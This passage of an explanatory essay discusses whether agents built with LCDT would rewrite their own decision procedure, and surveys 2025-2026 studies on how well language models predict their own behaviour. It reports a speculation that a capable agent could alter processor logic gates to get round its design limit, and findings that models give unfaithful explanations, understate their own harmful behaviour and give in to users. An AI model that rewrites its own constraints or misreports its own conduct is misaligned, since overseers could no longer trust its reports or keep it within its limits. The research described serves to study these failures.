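Steven Byrnes suggested in the same discussion that an agent able to build a causal model would realise that the model should include the missing links. Hubinger replied that the agent should already know this. To abandon LCDT, the agent would have to choose to change its own code, and it would use LCDT to make that choice. LCDT treats the agent's future self as another agent, so the agent sees no benefit in the change.

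If he is right, LCDT is stable under self-inspection because the agent loses nothing by learning that its model is false. But this depends on cutting every link. A weaker version in the proposal, which lets the agent influence one further decision, would rewrite itself in most of the test problems where it could. Another commenter doubts that even the full version would survive in a very capable agent, which might decide that it can't influence its future self but can change a few logic gates in a processor.

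False beliefs are more fragile than false models of this kind. The baker can no longer deter newcomers if he works out that he would share the market with them and they can tell he knows this. If the biased learner reads a log of every payoff and corrects her values, her noisy choices will go wrong more often. Correcting her values would have done no harm if she had first made her choices less noisy.

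A designer who plans to let an agent examine itself should first find out what its false beliefs do and install replacements for them. The agent also needs to know why it has each odd rule, or it may delete one that seems to do nothing, as an agent that plays chicken might. Inspection is less risky for a two-store agent, because if it discovers that it evaluates acts it will never take, it has only learned how it chooses.

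### How well language models predict themselves

A two-store agent also needs accurate entries in its stores. Researchers can test the accuracy of an artificial agent's beliefs about itself using *language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can ask a model what it would have answered if the question had been different, and then ask it the different question. Such studies don't test whether false beliefs are useful. For that, researchers would have to correct a model's mistakes about itself and see whether it then did better or worse at something else.

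In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make yes-or-no predictions. In one task, they gave each model a person's age and level of education and asked it to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so they could collect the model's prediction for every one. They then asked the model to change a person's details so that it would have made the opposite prediction.

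The models succeeded 97% of the time on average, but usually by changing far more than they had to. In a similar task about house prices, the model o3 often turned a cheap house into the largest one allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change needed, success on the income task fell to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time. One model's written reasoning showed no attempt to predict its own answers. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

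Errors of this kind also occur outside such tables. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) describes a model that had to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer would be 25, but produced one whose answer was 22.

Larger models seem to be better at identifying what would change their own answers. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, gave ten models film reviews and pairs of sentences, and asked them to edit each text so that their own classification would change. The edits worked about 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to identify its reasons first made its edits look more sensible to people but work less often.

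A model's account of its reasons can still help someone else predict it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Other models saw the tested model's answer to one case, with or without its explanation, and predicted its answer to the other. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of them misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

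Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much less self-knowledge. They asked models to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with the models' behaviour. The models included more recent ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match between predictions and behaviour, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

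| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
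| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The models' estimates seem to contain some information about how AI systems behave, but little about how the models themselves differ from other systems. The models also gave rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These results don't necessarily contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model's explanation of an answer it has just given may help others predict its answer to a similar case, even if the model doesn't know how often it gives in to users. Researchers also disagree about what earlier successes at self-prediction show. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behavior did better than other models trained to predict that behavior. It also cites critics who attribute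 the advantage to a model resembling itself more than any other model does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence that models have special access to their own states mixed.

Training might improve a model's self-knowledge, but it can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model trained on its own record partly described its earlier behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained a model to say how its answer would change if, for example, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. The correct answers in training came from the model's original behaviour, but its behaviour drifted as training went on. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time,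 and 82% and 63% of the time in two other tasks. This happened only when the training also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

A model can also find out what it would have done by running the altered case. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and measured how much knowing the applicant's race and gender shifted their answers. They used the logarithm of the odds of answering yes, so a shift of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. For GPT-4.1, the average shift was 3.85. When they asked it what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, its answer was 9.24 away from its actual decision without that information, which is further than if it had ignored the request and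 decided as usual.

The researchers then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves. If the question left out race and gender, the copy's answer showed what the model would have decided without them, and both models usually adopted it. This method brought their answers closer than any other to the ones they gave without knowing race and gender. However, the models seldom consulted a copy. GPT-4.1 did so in 35% of cases when asked what it would have decided without the information, and in 24% when told to ignore it. In a separate test about disputes between a user and someone else, the models were more likely to accept the copy's verdict when it favoured the user.

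Consulting a copy takes extra time and computation, and it works only if the question leaves out the right details. But it gives the model an accurate answer about a situation it was never in, and the model doesn't have to believe it could have decided differently in the situation it was in.
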